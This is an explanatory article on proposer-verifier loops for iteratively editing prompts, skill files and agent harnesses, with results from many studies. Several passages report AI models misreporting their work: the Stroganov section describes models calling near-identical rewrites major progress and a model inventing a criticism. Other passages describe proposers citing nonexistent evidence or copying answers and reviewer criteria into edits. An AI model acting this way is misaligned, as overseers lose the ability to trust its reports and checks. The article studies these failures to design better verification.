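# Verifying a Model's Proposed Edits Before Keeping Them: Proposer-Verifier Loops in Iterative Self-Improvement

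## What is a proposer-verifier loop?

A proposer-verifier loop is a procedure for improving a document or a program by repeated editing. A language model (the proposer) suggests a change, a separate stage (the verifier) examines it, and a fixed rule either keeps the change or restores the previous version. The next round starts from the version that was kept. The loop edits a text that a model works from, such as its instructions, or a program that it writes, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

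The loop needs a verifier because a bad edit can read exactly like a good one. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested short instructions for Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The model got 71.8% right with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together". An instruction that combined the two sounds at least as good as either, but with it the model got only 49.4% right.

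### One round on an arithmetic prompt

Take a prompt that tells a model to think step by step and finish with a number. One problem that Yang and colleagues print runs roughly like this: Beatrix has 30 books, Alannah has 20 more than Beatrix, and Queen has one fifth more than Alannah, so how many have they together? Alannah has 50, Queen has 60, and the total is 140. Suppose the model answers 90, because it gave Queen one fifth of Alannah's books instead of one fifth more. (Only the problem is real. The failure and the scores below are hypothetical.)

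1. The proposer reads the prompt, the problem, the model's working and the right answer, and writes a diagnosis: the model confuses "a fraction more than" with "a fraction of".
2. It proposes one new line for the prompt, which tells the model to work out the fraction and then add it to the original quantity.
3. The verifier runs the old prompt and the new prompt on the same 100 problems, none of which the proposer has seen. The old prompt solves 73 and the new one 76.
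4. Under a rule that keeps any edit with a higher score, the new line stays. Had the new prompt solved only 71, the loop would have gone back to the old one.
5. The next round begins with the longer prompt and a fresh failure.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, ran a loop very close to this one. A stronger model, gpt-4o, criticised and rewrote the prompt of a weaker one, gpt-3.5-turbo, using three training problems per round for twelve rounds. After each round, they scored the new prompt on validation problems and adopted it only if it did better than the previous one. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.9% with the first prompt to 81.1% with the last, which measures the effect of the whole loop, not of the validation check alone. The final prompt included instructions for the model to restate the problem in its own words and recheck its calculations. DSPy, a rival optimiser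 that adds worked examples to the prompt and leaves the instructions unchanged, also reached 81.1%.

### The roles and the things they edit

The thing under edit is the *artifact*. The current version is the *incumbent*, and the version with the proposed edit applied is the *candidate*. The *acceptance gate* is the rule that turns the verifier's findings into a decision. Write $a_t$ for the incumbent in round $t$, $a'$ for the candidate, and $S(a)$ for an artifact's score on the *validation set*, the tasks that decide which edits stay. The simplest gate, the *greedy rule*, is then

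$$a_{t+1} = \begin{cases} a' & \text{if } S(a') > S(a_t) \\ a_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A further set of tasks, the *test set*, stays out of the loop until the end and measures the result.

In the broad sense, a verifier can be a program, a test run, a statistical test, another model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for mechanisms with some guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and calls the rest judges. It matters a great deal which of the two a loop has.

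Prompts are the simplest artifact. A *skill file* is a reusable document that tells an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) how to carry out a kind of task. *ContractSkill* (2026) applies the loop to skills for agents that operate websites. The agent runs the skill, a verifier reports the failing step with an error code, and a repair module writes one to three small patches. The gate accepts a patched skill $s'$ over the current skill $s$ only if $J(s') > J(s)$, where

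$$J(s) = \mathrm{Succ}(s) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(s) - \gamma\,\mathrm{Edit}(s, s_0).$$

The first term rewards success, and the other two penalize running cost and distance from the original skill $s_0$. A patch that improves success only slightly but rewrites much of the skill can therefore fail verification.

The artifact can also be a standalone program or an agent's *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, rules and code around a model whose weights stay fixed. *Veritas* (2026) used a loop to improve a harness that produces verifiers for agent tasks. In each round, a model or a researcher proposed one edit. A mechanical check rejected edits that could fit individual tasks, for instance by naming a benchmark. The remaining edits were kept only if they improved agreement with the official labels on validation tasks, which left four edits after 32 rounds.

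### Why a kept edit is different from a chosen answer

Checking a model's output is also common outside such loops. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes verifier-based reranking, in which a model writes several complete solutions to one problem and a verifier picks the most promising. If the verifier picks badly, that answer is wrong, but the error doesn't affect the next problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly distinguish, within their own method, between improving a solution, which only has to serve the current query, and improving a prompt, which must work on future questions.

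Chen and colleagues order improvements by how long they last. A refined answer disappears when the episode ends, while kept edits to a harness or a skill persist and accumulate indefinitely. A corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it.

Suppose the arithmetic prompt's gain of three problems was luck. The new line does nothing for most questions, and on some it leads the model to add a fraction where the problem requires the fraction alone. When the proposer sees those failures, it may well add an exception to the line instead of deleting it. If the exception scores higher than the damaged incumbent, the loop keeps it too. Because the loop compares each edit only with the version just before it, a run of accepted edits can include repairs to damage the loop itself caused.

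### Where the loop came from

Generating candidates and testing them is one of the oldest search methods in artificial intelligence. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate a population of candidates and breed from the best, are a large family of such methods. Language models changed how candidates are generated, since a model can read a description of a failure and propose a change to fix it.

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues built this into ProTeGi, an optimiser for classification prompts described in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). ProTeGi runs a prompt on a batch of 64 labelled examples, puts the errors in groups of four, and has a model list reasons why the prompt could have got them wrong. The "gradient" in the title is a metaphor for this written criticism. A second request turns each reason into an edited prompt, and a third produces paraphrases.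 ProTeGi then scores the candidates on sampled data and keeps four for the next round. Over four tasks, the method improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3%, but performance on unseen examples peaked after about three rounds. Pryzant and colleagues suggest overfitting or a local optimum as possible causes.

OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, does not use written criticism. At each step, its proposer is given a few sample problems and the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, and it writes eight new instructions. To limit computation, the loop scored each instruction on only 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems, about 260. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," reached 80.2% on the full test set. TextGrad, introduced in 2024, returned to written criticism and extended it from single prompts to systems of several connected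 components.

A parallel line of work edited programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a frozen model writes functions and an evaluator runs them. The evaluator discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores for use in later prompts. After about a million samples, one program generated a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before. Anyone can check by computation that no three of the points are in a line, without having to trust the model that wrote the program.

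Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the approach from single functions to whole files of code and cut the number of samples from millions to thousands. The system picks a parent program from its database, requests a set of changes, applies them, runs the evaluator and stores the child. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. A person has to supply the automated evaluator, so the system can't handle problems that need manual experiments. According to Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google has since deployed some of the resulting algorithms in critical parts of its infrastructure. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists similar open-source systems built by others, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

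These program searches keep a population of candidates, whereas the arithmetic example kept one incumbent. This slightly reduces the compounding problem, because a misleading high scorer becomes one parent among many and the search can still return to the other candidates.

### What "separate" can mean

Nearly all such systems are described as having a separate verification stage, but these stages differ considerably. The weakest is a second call to the same model with the same material. Chen and colleagues report that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, so this kind of check deserves little trust on its own.

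Hiding the first attempt from the checker takes almost no extra effort and can help. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested this on single answers, with no persisting artifact. One model, Llama 65B, drafted an answer, planned questions to check its facts, answered them and wrote a corrected version. In the joint variant, the model could see the draft while answering the checking questions. The two-step variant put only the questions in a fresh prompt, and the factored variant gave each question its own prompt. On 56 requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, 17% of the names were correct with no verification, 29% with the joint variant, 36% with the two-step variant and 32% with the factored one. But the two-step variant also cut the average number of correct names per list from 0.59 to 0.38. On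 MultiSpanQA, a set of factual questions whose answers have several parts, precision was 50% whether or not the model could see its draft.

A different model can do the checking, which helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. But using the same model for both roles is not always a weakness. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used PaLM 2-L both to write instructions and to solve problems with them, and the instructions still improved substantially. The score came from comparing the model's answers with known ones, so the model's opinion of its own instructions did not affect the decision.

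The data used to propose and verify edits can also be separate. *Veritas* split every benchmark into fit, validation and test tasks before its loop began, so that an edit inspired by one set of tasks had to succeed on another. The verifier can also be a program with no model in it, like FunSearch's evaluator. For agents in business software, *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) similarly requires that a result be observed through a different code path from the one that produced it. For example, if a spreadsheet formula evaluates differently from how it was written, the discrepancy shows up only when something other than the process that wrote it reads the sheet.

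None of these separations implies the others. A program that scores the candidate on the same problems the proposer studied is independent of the model but relies on the same data. A second model that receives the proposer's diagnosis in its prompt has different weights but much the same information.

### Two questions about an edit

A verifier can check whether an edit's stated grounds are true and whether the edit helps. A *static check* examines the edit and its grounds without running the edited artifact. In the arithmetic example, someone can check the grounds by reading the model's working on the book problem to see whether it divided 50 by 5 and stopped there. Finding out whether the edit helps requires an *execution check*, which runs the edited artifact on tasks and scores the results. An edit with false grounds is a *hallucinated edit*, and one that fails to improve true performance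 is a *spurious edit*, regardless of the reason given for it.

An edit can both rest on a wrong diagnosis and change the task. Pryzant and colleagues give an example from a prompt for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules. The prompt had missed a message that asked for child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The model's criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and the edit changed the question to whether a message was related to child grooming. The diagnosis was wrong because detecting jailbreaks was the task, and the edit replaced that task with another. A reader could reject the edit without testing it, and it would very likely fail a test on the labelled messages too.

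Most early optimisers checked only whether an edit improved results. The validation step in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' prompt experiments, for example, compared scores without checking the criticism that led to the new prompt. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a check on the reasoning. It splits the reasoning into steps, has a model write variants of them, and takes a majority vote. In its best configuration, accuracy rose modestly, from 68.2% to 70.4%, with an average of 5.9 model calls. The vote measures agreement among model outputs, which doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is correct.

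OPRO's instructions come without reasons, so they can be judged only by their scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reran the method on GSM8K with smaller models. For LLaMA-2-7b, the search settled on the instruction "The correlation is present", which has no apparent connection to arithmetic. Accuracy was 29.81% with this instruction and 24.26% with the usual step-by-step phrase. The search settled on the same instruction for the much larger LLaMA-2-70b, but there it scored 27.98%, compared with 39.35% for the usual phrase.

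## How do proposed edits go wrong?

A hallucinated edit can still help, and an edit can be spurious even when its grounds are true. For example, the proposer justified the new line about fractions in the arithmetic prompt by citing a confusion between "a fifth of" and "a fifth more than". Four situations are possible here, all hypothetical.

| | The edit helps | The edit does not help |
|---|---|---|
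| The stated reason is true | The model often confuses the two phrases, and the new line stops it. | The model confused them once. The line changes nothing on other problems. |
| The stated reason is false | The model had misread a number. The line helps anyway, because it makes the model write out more steps. | The model had misread a number, and the line survives on a lucky score. |

In real loops, some edits have a sound reason but fail to improve the score, while others improve the score despite a faulty reason. Both kinds are hard to verify because checking the reason and checking the score give opposite results.

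### A useful edit with a false reason

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, traced one such edit to its origin. The task was Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles in which characters accuse each other of lying and the model must say whether each of three people tells the truth. Sometimes the clues don't settle this, and the right answer is "unknown".

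In one round the model answered "unknown" for all three people. A second model, acting as critic without an answer key, replied that all three told the truth. This was wrong, because the clues did not determine whether one of them did. The next step turned the criticism into a general claim about the puzzles, and the prompt ended up with a rule that they are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

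The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because it nearly banned the answer "unknown", and most of the model's "unknown" answers were mistakes. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections by removing each one and by running each alone, and found that the section with this rule was the one that mattered. When the feedback came from the real answer key, the loop usually produced a milder, more accurate instruction, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model often gave up early instead of following this advice fully, so the more accurate instruction scored worse.

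Melcer and colleagues also tested whether edits need an accurate diagnosis of the failures to be useful. They ran TextGrad-type optimisers with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Web of Lies, graduate-level science questions and arithmetic with made-up operators. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers in the proposer's material with wrong ones. Accuracy on the test questions did not fall significantly in any comparison, which suggests that the diagnosis was not what made the edits useful.

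The finding is fairly solid for loops without a validation step, because 30 runs per setting are enough to detect a large effect about four times in five. It is close to uninformative for loops with validation, which had only five runs per setting and would miss a large effect nearly nine times in ten.

Melcer and colleagues think most of the benefit came from general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to fit the length limit. A model can write such advice after seeing almost any failure, real or invented, or none at all. When they asked for a better prompt without supplying any data, accuracy still rose on the science questions and the arithmetic. But on Web of Lies, leaving the answers out hurt the runs without a gate, although wrong answers had not. Perhaps this is because even a random answer usually contradicts "unknown" and so reveals the model's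 tendency to give up.

In the study's follow-up on Web of Lies, the loop with a gate and five candidates per round clearly beat the loop with no gate ($p = 0.0014$), but a gate with one candidate per round made no detectable difference ($p = 0.44$). At least in this setting, the gain seems to have come more from having several edits to choose from than from blocking bad ones.

### A wrong diagnosis

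A proposed edit can be useful by luck even when the reason given for it is false. But a wrong diagnosis can lead the loop to try to fix problems that do not exist while the real fault remains.

The best-documented example involves GEPA, an optimiser in which a model writes an analysis of failures and then rewrites the prompt. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts that no other candidate beats in every respect. *GEPA* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, suggests that instructions written this way can generalise better than worked examples. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA starting from its official prompt for GSM8K. A small model (Qwen3-4B) solved the problems, and a slightly larger one (Qwen3-8B) wrote the edits.

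The official prompt is defective because it asks for the final answer in the first output field and the worked solution in the second. A language model writes from beginning to end, so it gives its answer before it has done any working. The model got 23.81% of the 1,319 test problems right with the fields in this order, and 85.59% after Liu and colleagues swapped them by hand.

GEPA never swapped them. Its edits were based on diagnoses of faulty arithmetic and reading, and accuracy after optimisation was 13.50%. One accepted edit added definitions ("round trip" means double the one-way distance) and corrections copied from single problems, including a reminder that 250 + 375 + 320 is 945, not 940. The sum is right, and the model presumably did get it wrong, but as a standing instruction the reminder can help only on a problem that contains the same sum.

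Liu and colleagues' alternative, VISTA, separates the diagnosis from the rewriting. In a typical round, one model proposes three labelled hypotheses about the failure, another writes a separate edit for each, and the edit that gains most on a batch of eight problems goes forward to validation. This makes it possible to compare diagnoses directly. In one round they report, an edit aimed at the field order raised the starting prompt's score on 50 validation problems from 30% to 86%, while an edit aimed at the reasoning strategy raised the same prompt's score to 34%.

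VISTA reached 87.57% on the test set, but this is weaker evidence that it can diagnose faults than it seems. Its hypotheses come mostly from a hand-written list of failure types, and the first entry is the fault in this test, a final answer that comes before the reasoning. Without the list, VISTA scored 22.97%. So a checklist helps a great deal when it includes the fault, but the models did not find this one without it.

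The fall to 13.50% is less certain than GEPA's failure to find the fault, which happened with both models that wrote edits. The fall comes from a single random seed, and when GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits instead, GEPA finished at 23.43%, almost exactly where it began. In the printed GEPA run, the best prompt scored 38% on validation, up from 26%. Chance variation on 50 problems can't easily explain the gap between 38% and 13.50%, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

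GEPA can recover from other bad starting prompts, though. *ESPO* (2026) gave it deliberately weak ones on seven datasets, and average accuracy rose from 31.12% to 70.91%. *ESPO* presents a competing optimiser, so there is no obvious reason for it to overstate GEPA's results. The difference may be how easy the fault is to spot. One of *ESPO*'s weak prompts told the model to lean towards "negative" when it classified tweets, which is easy to identify as the cause when positive tweets come back labelled negative. The order of two output fields is easier to miss because it looks like mere formatting.

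### Rules fitted to one case

A proposer that is shown only failures tends to write a rule for each one, and the rules accumulate. The line about 945 is an example of this.

In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a prompt over twelve rounds of edits. The starting prompt scored 74.1%, and an edit based on a failed problem raised accuracy to 88.9%. Further unchecked edits based on hard cases produced a prompt of more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and accuracy fell to 73.2%.

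In another run, on yes/no questions, the prompt accumulated an instruction to define what counts as a "project" for each entity, with categories such as TV shows and spinoffs. That instruction must have come from one particular question. The prompt also told the model to check its conclusion against a known correct answer, which the model doesn't have.

Xu and colleagues also compared edits based on failures with edits based on successes. The same starting prompt had an accuracy of 74.1%, and an edit based on a correctly answered problem cut this to 38.5%. The cause is visible in their instructions to the critic, which call for creative and critical suggestions whether or not anything went wrong. A model given these instructions will find fault even with a good answer, so the resulting edit almost inevitably rests on a false criticism.

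But 38.5% is an extreme case. Their fuller comparison used gpt-3.5-turbo to answer the questions and gpt-4o to write the edits, and gave these accuracies (%):

| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback from correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback from correct and incorrect answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback from errors only, no gate | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
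| Feedback from errors only, with gate | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

On these tasks, feedback from correct answers did roughly nothing, or slight harm.

The gate in the last row addresses the decay. In round $t$, the loop takes four problems that the current prompt fails and generates three candidates. It also draws 20 problems from a pool that the initial prompt solved. Let $I$ be a candidate's gain in accuracy on the four hard problems and $R$ its loss on the 20 old ones. The best candidate replaces the current prompt only if

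$$I - \lambda_t \max(0, R) > 0, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t.$$

Suppose a candidate fixes one of the four hard problems and breaks three of the 20. Then $I = 0.25$ and $R = 0.15$. In round 0 the result is $0.25 - 1.5 \times 0.15 = 0.025$, so the edit passes, but in round 5 it is $0.25 - 2.0 \times 0.15 = -0.05$, so the edit is rejected. The gate becomes stricter as the prompt gets longer.

It has a gap, though, because the four hard problems are the same ones the critic has just studied. A rule that fits only one of them still gets full credit for fixing it, and is accepted if it doesn't hurt results on the 20 old problems. Using a separate validation set to choose among the saved prompts at the end limits the damage, but doesn't remove the rule from a prompt that scores best overall.

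Scores were only 1.7 to 3.5 points higher with the gate, averaged over three runs on test sets of 100 questions. On Object Counting, checking against five old problems gave a score of 92.0%, checking against 20 gave 95.7%, and checking against 40 gave 91.0%. There is no good reason for 20 problems to work that much better than both five and 40, so differences of a few points here are probably noise.

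In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute overcorrection to feedback based only on failures, and their optimiser shows the proposer three successes alongside three failures. This is compatible with the earlier advice to learn only from errors, because they use the successes as examples of behaviour to preserve, not to criticise. After five rejected edits in a row, their loop also compresses the prompt, with instructions to turn case-specific rules into general ones.

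Decay isn't inevitable either. Melcer and colleagues ran their loop for 100 rounds and saw no sign of overfitting. Accuracy on the training problems was about the same after ten passes through the data as after one. They used a much stronger model than gpt-3.5-turbo and did not restrict the feedback to errors, and either difference could explain the lack of decay.

### New wording and claimed progress

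Some edits barely change anything, although the model proposing them claims they do. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations it set up itself, and then either kept the draft or declared itself finished. The models had no answer key or outside score. Over 54 runs, GPT-4o discarded only 9 of its 252 drafts, while Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 63 of 88.

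Stroganov told GPT-4o to create a better version of itself and let one run continue to version 101. It never stopped on its own. GPT-4o described version 50, which is typical, as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. The text had the same eight sections as version 49, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded", "Adaptive" to "Dynamic" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering". Grok-4 made smaller edits and similar claims. It once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result a "genuine step forward".

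To test whether such edits had any effect, Stroganov sampled kept versions and had the model answer one of its own test questions under both the old and the new prompt. The same model then compared the two answers without knowing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No stable preference |
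|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's verdict changed all 20 times when the order of the two versions was swapped. This could mean that its rewriting achieved nothing, or that GPT-4o is a poor judge that favours one position. GPT-5.1's result is in one way more worrying, because its judge could tell the versions apart and mostly preferred the old ones. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the answers became wordier and less concrete. Most of Claude's wins came from the first prompt it wrote, which was compared with no prompt at all.

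Stroganov searched all 631 notes and justifications that the models wrote in the runs where they were asked for improvement, and found none that treated a difference between two versions as possible noise.

In the same experiments, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 running under a draft prompt was asked what it would change. It replied that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times and that the repetition might overemphasise the point. The word did not appear in the prompt. When the copy running the test pointed this out, the other conceded that it had made the criticism up. This is one conversation out of 3,727, so it shows that such inventions happen but not how often. Without the follow-up question, the next edit might have been an attempt to trim repetition that didn't exist.

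### What reading can reveal and what needs a test run

Invented citations are the easiest of these errors to catch, because a text search shows whether a quoted word is there. Rules fitted to one case are nearly as easy to spot, because they tend to contain names, numbers or categories that make sense only for the original problem, like the sum of 945 or the TV spinoffs. A single counterexample can refute a false generalisation. For example, one puzzle marked "unknown" in the answer key refutes the rule that every puzzle has a definite answer.

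Comparing two versions also exposes an edit that only swaps adjectives but is described as a larger change. Only running the edited version can show whether it has an effect, because a few words can matter a great deal, as they did in PaLM 2-L's combined instruction.

Wrong diagnoses are harder to catch. Everything GEPA added to the GSM8K prompt reads like sensible advice about arithmetic, and someone who reviewed the edit alone would probably approve it. A reviewer who read the whole prompt and knew how models generate text could have spotted the problem with the field order. Otherwise, the practical approach is to make the edits that rival diagnoses imply and test them on the same problems. This kind of test revealed the gap between 86% and 34%.

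When a useless edit comes with a true reason, a verifier can't catch it by reading, because the reason contains no error. The verifier also needs a run to detect the slow decay that Xu and colleagues measured, and that run must include problems that earlier versions could already solve.

A test run can also miss a bad edit. The rule against answering "unknown" would pass any check based on accuracy, as long as puzzles with no definite answer were as rare in the validation set as in the training set. If the prompt were later used on a batch in which half the puzzles had no definite answer, the rule would push the model to make up answers to them. Whether to keep such an edit depends on how confident one is that future tasks will resemble the validation set, and the score doesn't measure that resemblance.

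## What can be checked before an edit is run?

Static checks take far less time and compute than running an agent. A program can look up a citation almost instantly, and a model can read an edit and its evidence in one call. *Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) reports that a single programming task in its experiments took a median of 1.5 million tokens and about 22 minutes. It therefore makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute and to run tests only on the edits that pass.

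Their gate, which they call the Notary, used static checks alone, and they then measured whether the admitted edits did any good. The edits changed the rules of a group of agents that resolve issues (bug reports and requests) in software projects. One agent plans a change, a second writes the code, a third reviews it and a fourth responds to the review. The result is a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The system separates three roles:

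- The reviewer observes. It comments on each change, and its own prompt stays fixed and hidden from the other agents.
- The retrospective agent proposes. After every ten pull requests it reads the comments, plans and test outcomes, and suggests rules to add, replace, merge or delete for the planning, coding and fixing agents.
- The Notary decides. It consists of deterministic checks, a judging model and a final step that shortens rule lists that have grown too long.

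An append-only ledger records every proposal with its cited evidence, the decision and the reason for it. The retrospective agent receives the previous round's rejections so that it doesn't repeat the same proposals. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the model for every role.

### Does the cited evidence exist?

Each proposal had to cite at least two review comments, or one comment and one ledger entry. A program checked that the cited identifiers existed. Of the 89 proposals, 8 failed because they cited comments that did not exist, although the proposer had the real ones in its input.

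The lookup itself makes almost no mistakes, though it rejects a sound proposal if an identifier is mistyped. It works only because the proposer has to cite identifiers. A program can't look up a reason such as "the model often confuses these two phrases."

A program can also count the cases that support an edit before the edit is written. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's loop for editing the harness of an agent that answers questions about sports data. When the agent fails, a model writes a "repair intent" that names the likely cause and the part of the harness to change. The loop groups intents that have the same target and writes an edit only when the number of distinct cases in a group reaches a threshold. Cases of a rare problem can accumulate over several days.

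### Scope and size

Rule lists tend to grow, which is a reason to limit their length. The Notary allowed three edits per agent per round and 3,000 tokens of learned rules per agent. The second limit had no effect, because the longest list reached only 820 tokens. The loop never deleted a rule in 40 rounds of edits. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues now suggest a limit of about 400 tokens, close to the length of the original lists, which would force the loop to merge or remove old rules.

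Other systems limit how much one edit can change. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) corrects users' questions before a small model answers them, so its edits don't persist. It rejects a rewrite if too many words differ from the original, if it is more than 2.4 times as long, or if it loses names, numbers or quotations. The same checks would work in a loop and need no model, but they don't measure meaning. An edit to the arithmetic prompt that changed "add the fraction to the original quantity" to "subtract the fraction from the original quantity" would pass all three and reverse the instruction.

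The sports system limits the content of an edit according to the cause of the failure. An edit to the global prompt must state a behaviour that applies across tasks and can't contain numerical answers or facts about particular players. An edit to a skill can affect only one family of tasks. A rule of this kind would have kept GEPA's reminder about the sum of 945 out of a general arithmetic prompt. If the agent failed because it ignored a rule it already had, the loop makes no edit, which seems sensible because the agent could ignore a second copy too.

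### Contradictions with existing rules

Checking for contradictions usually requires a model, because two rules can conflict without sharing a word. The Notary's judging model compared each proposal with the agents' fixed instructions and learned rules. It could reject a contradictory rule or turn it into a replacement for the old one. It rejected only one proposal for this reason. Contradictions may have been rare, or the model may have missed some, and there is no way to tell without an independent count.

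Rules can also interfere with each other when neither contradicts the other on paper. Fishchuk, in *Gemini-Driven Automated Prompt Engineering for Mining High-Volume Sustainability Reports at ING Bank*, a thesis at the University of Twente, tests each new instruction $r$ by adding it alone to the starting prompt $p_0$. A model then marks pairs of instructions that contradict each other, and a solver picks the set $X$ that maximizes

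$$\sum_{r \in X} \big[S(p_0 + r) - S(p_0)\big]$$

with no marked pair in it. The sum assumes that gains add up. They often didn't: the combined prompt sometimes scored lower on the training documents than one of its instructions had scored alone.

### Answers copied from the data

A proposer that has seen the right answers can write them into the artifact. This risk is high in *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), where an agent attempts each training task both normally and with the correct answer supplied. A second model compares the two runs to find the step where the failed one went wrong, then edits the harness. The comparison improves the diagnosis, but it also means the second model bases its edit on material that contains many of the answers.

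The quality gate has two filters. In the first, a judging model scores each edited file from 0 to 1 on how much it embeds failed questions and their answers, and the gate blocks the edit if the score is above 0.8. The second filter blocks any edit that adds more than five worked examples to one file, a problem called prompt bloat. The proposer receives the reason for a block and can revise the edit up to three times before the loop abandons it.

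A static check can catch an edit that contains the answers to the current batch of tasks. The next stage, a test run, can't catch this because Jiang and colleagues first score an edit on the batch that inspired it and on up to two recent batches, and such an edit would do very well on the current batch. The loop uses separate validation tasks only at the end of each pass through the training data, when it chooses among edits it has already accepted.

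On one in-house set of telecom network questions, accuracy was 86.9% with the quality gate and 80.1% without it. The gate probably helped, but Jiang and colleagues give no interval around either figure, and they removed both filters at once, so the difference can't be credited to the leakage filter alone. Removing the comparison with successful runs lowered accuracy much more, to 57.8%.

The Notary also used a simpler filter to keep the reviewer's criteria from leaking into the rules. If a rule copied those criteria, the agents could write code that met them without being any better. The program therefore rejected any proposal that shared six consecutive words with the reviewer's prompt, though a paraphrase would pass. No proposal failed this test, which isn't surprising, since the proposer never saw that prompt.

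### Is the evidence sufficient?

The static check that takes the most compute uses a model to judge whether the evidence supports the edit. The Notary's judging model checked whether each of the 81 proposals that had passed the lookup cited comments showing the same problem in two different changes, and whether its rule was specific enough to follow. It rejected 25 because the evidence was irrelevant or came from a single case. Including the one contradiction and the eight invented citations, the gate rejected 34 proposals and admitted the other 55.

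Many proposals were weakly supported, probably because the proposer had barely enough comments to draw on. The reviewer wrote about 0.45 comments per pull request, so each round of ten pull requests produced four or five. The proposer made about two proposals per round, and each needed at least one comment and usually two.

In a trial before the experiment, the judging model rejected a deliberately unsupported proposal all five times. This shows that it didn't approve everything, but a single planted proposal is weak evidence of how well it handles less obvious cases.

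### What the admitted rules achieved

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues registered their design in advance and ran it on two Python projects: sqlglot, which translates between dialects of SQL, and dvc, which tracks versions of data. They ran the loop twice on each project, with 100 issues and ten rounds of edits per run, which produced 400 pull requests. They then had the agents work on 60 new issues per project to compare the original rules with the final rules from each run, which produced another 480. A pull request counted as resolving its issue if it passed tests that no agent ever saw.

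| On the new issues | Original rules | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, out of 240 attempts | 62 | 56 |
| Review comments | 114 | 100 |
| Planning sessions stopped for going in circles | 71 | 52 |
| Median tokens per pull request | 1.53 million | 1.57 million |
| Median minutes per pull request | 21.5 | 22.5 |

None of these changes is convincing. There were 11 attempts where only the original rules succeeded and 5 where only the final rules did, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five ($p = 0.21$). The drop in comments could be ordinary variation between runs, since two sets of runs with identical prompts on sqlglot produced 24 and 39 comments. Fewer planning sessions went in circles, but this was one of ten such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the $p$-value from 0.03 to 0.27.

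The test was insensitive because 103 of the 120 issues had the same outcome in all four attempts, so the rules could show an effect on only 17. If the attempts are treated as independent, a rough calculation from the counts gives a true change between a loss of six percentage points and a gain of one. The rules may have helped or hurt slightly, but they almost certainly didn't produce a large gain on this benchmark.

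### Why did nothing improve?

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues first blame the shortage of review comments. They had planned for about six per pull request, the rate in an earlier study with four reviewers. This study used one reviewer with a stricter standard, and the changes were smaller (a median of 26 lines instead of 93). The reviewer also commented on only 42% of the pull requests that later failed the hidden tests, so the proposer never received much of the evidence about real failures.

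The reason a session stopped would have been better evidence, but the retrospective agent never received it. The coding agent resolved none of 32 issues when it was stopped for going in circles or for exploring without progress, compared with 181 of 738 when it finished normally. Scarce evidence can explain why the proposals were weak, but not why 55 of them passed a check for sufficient evidence and still had no visible effect. Nobody has rerun the loop with more comments to see whether that would change.

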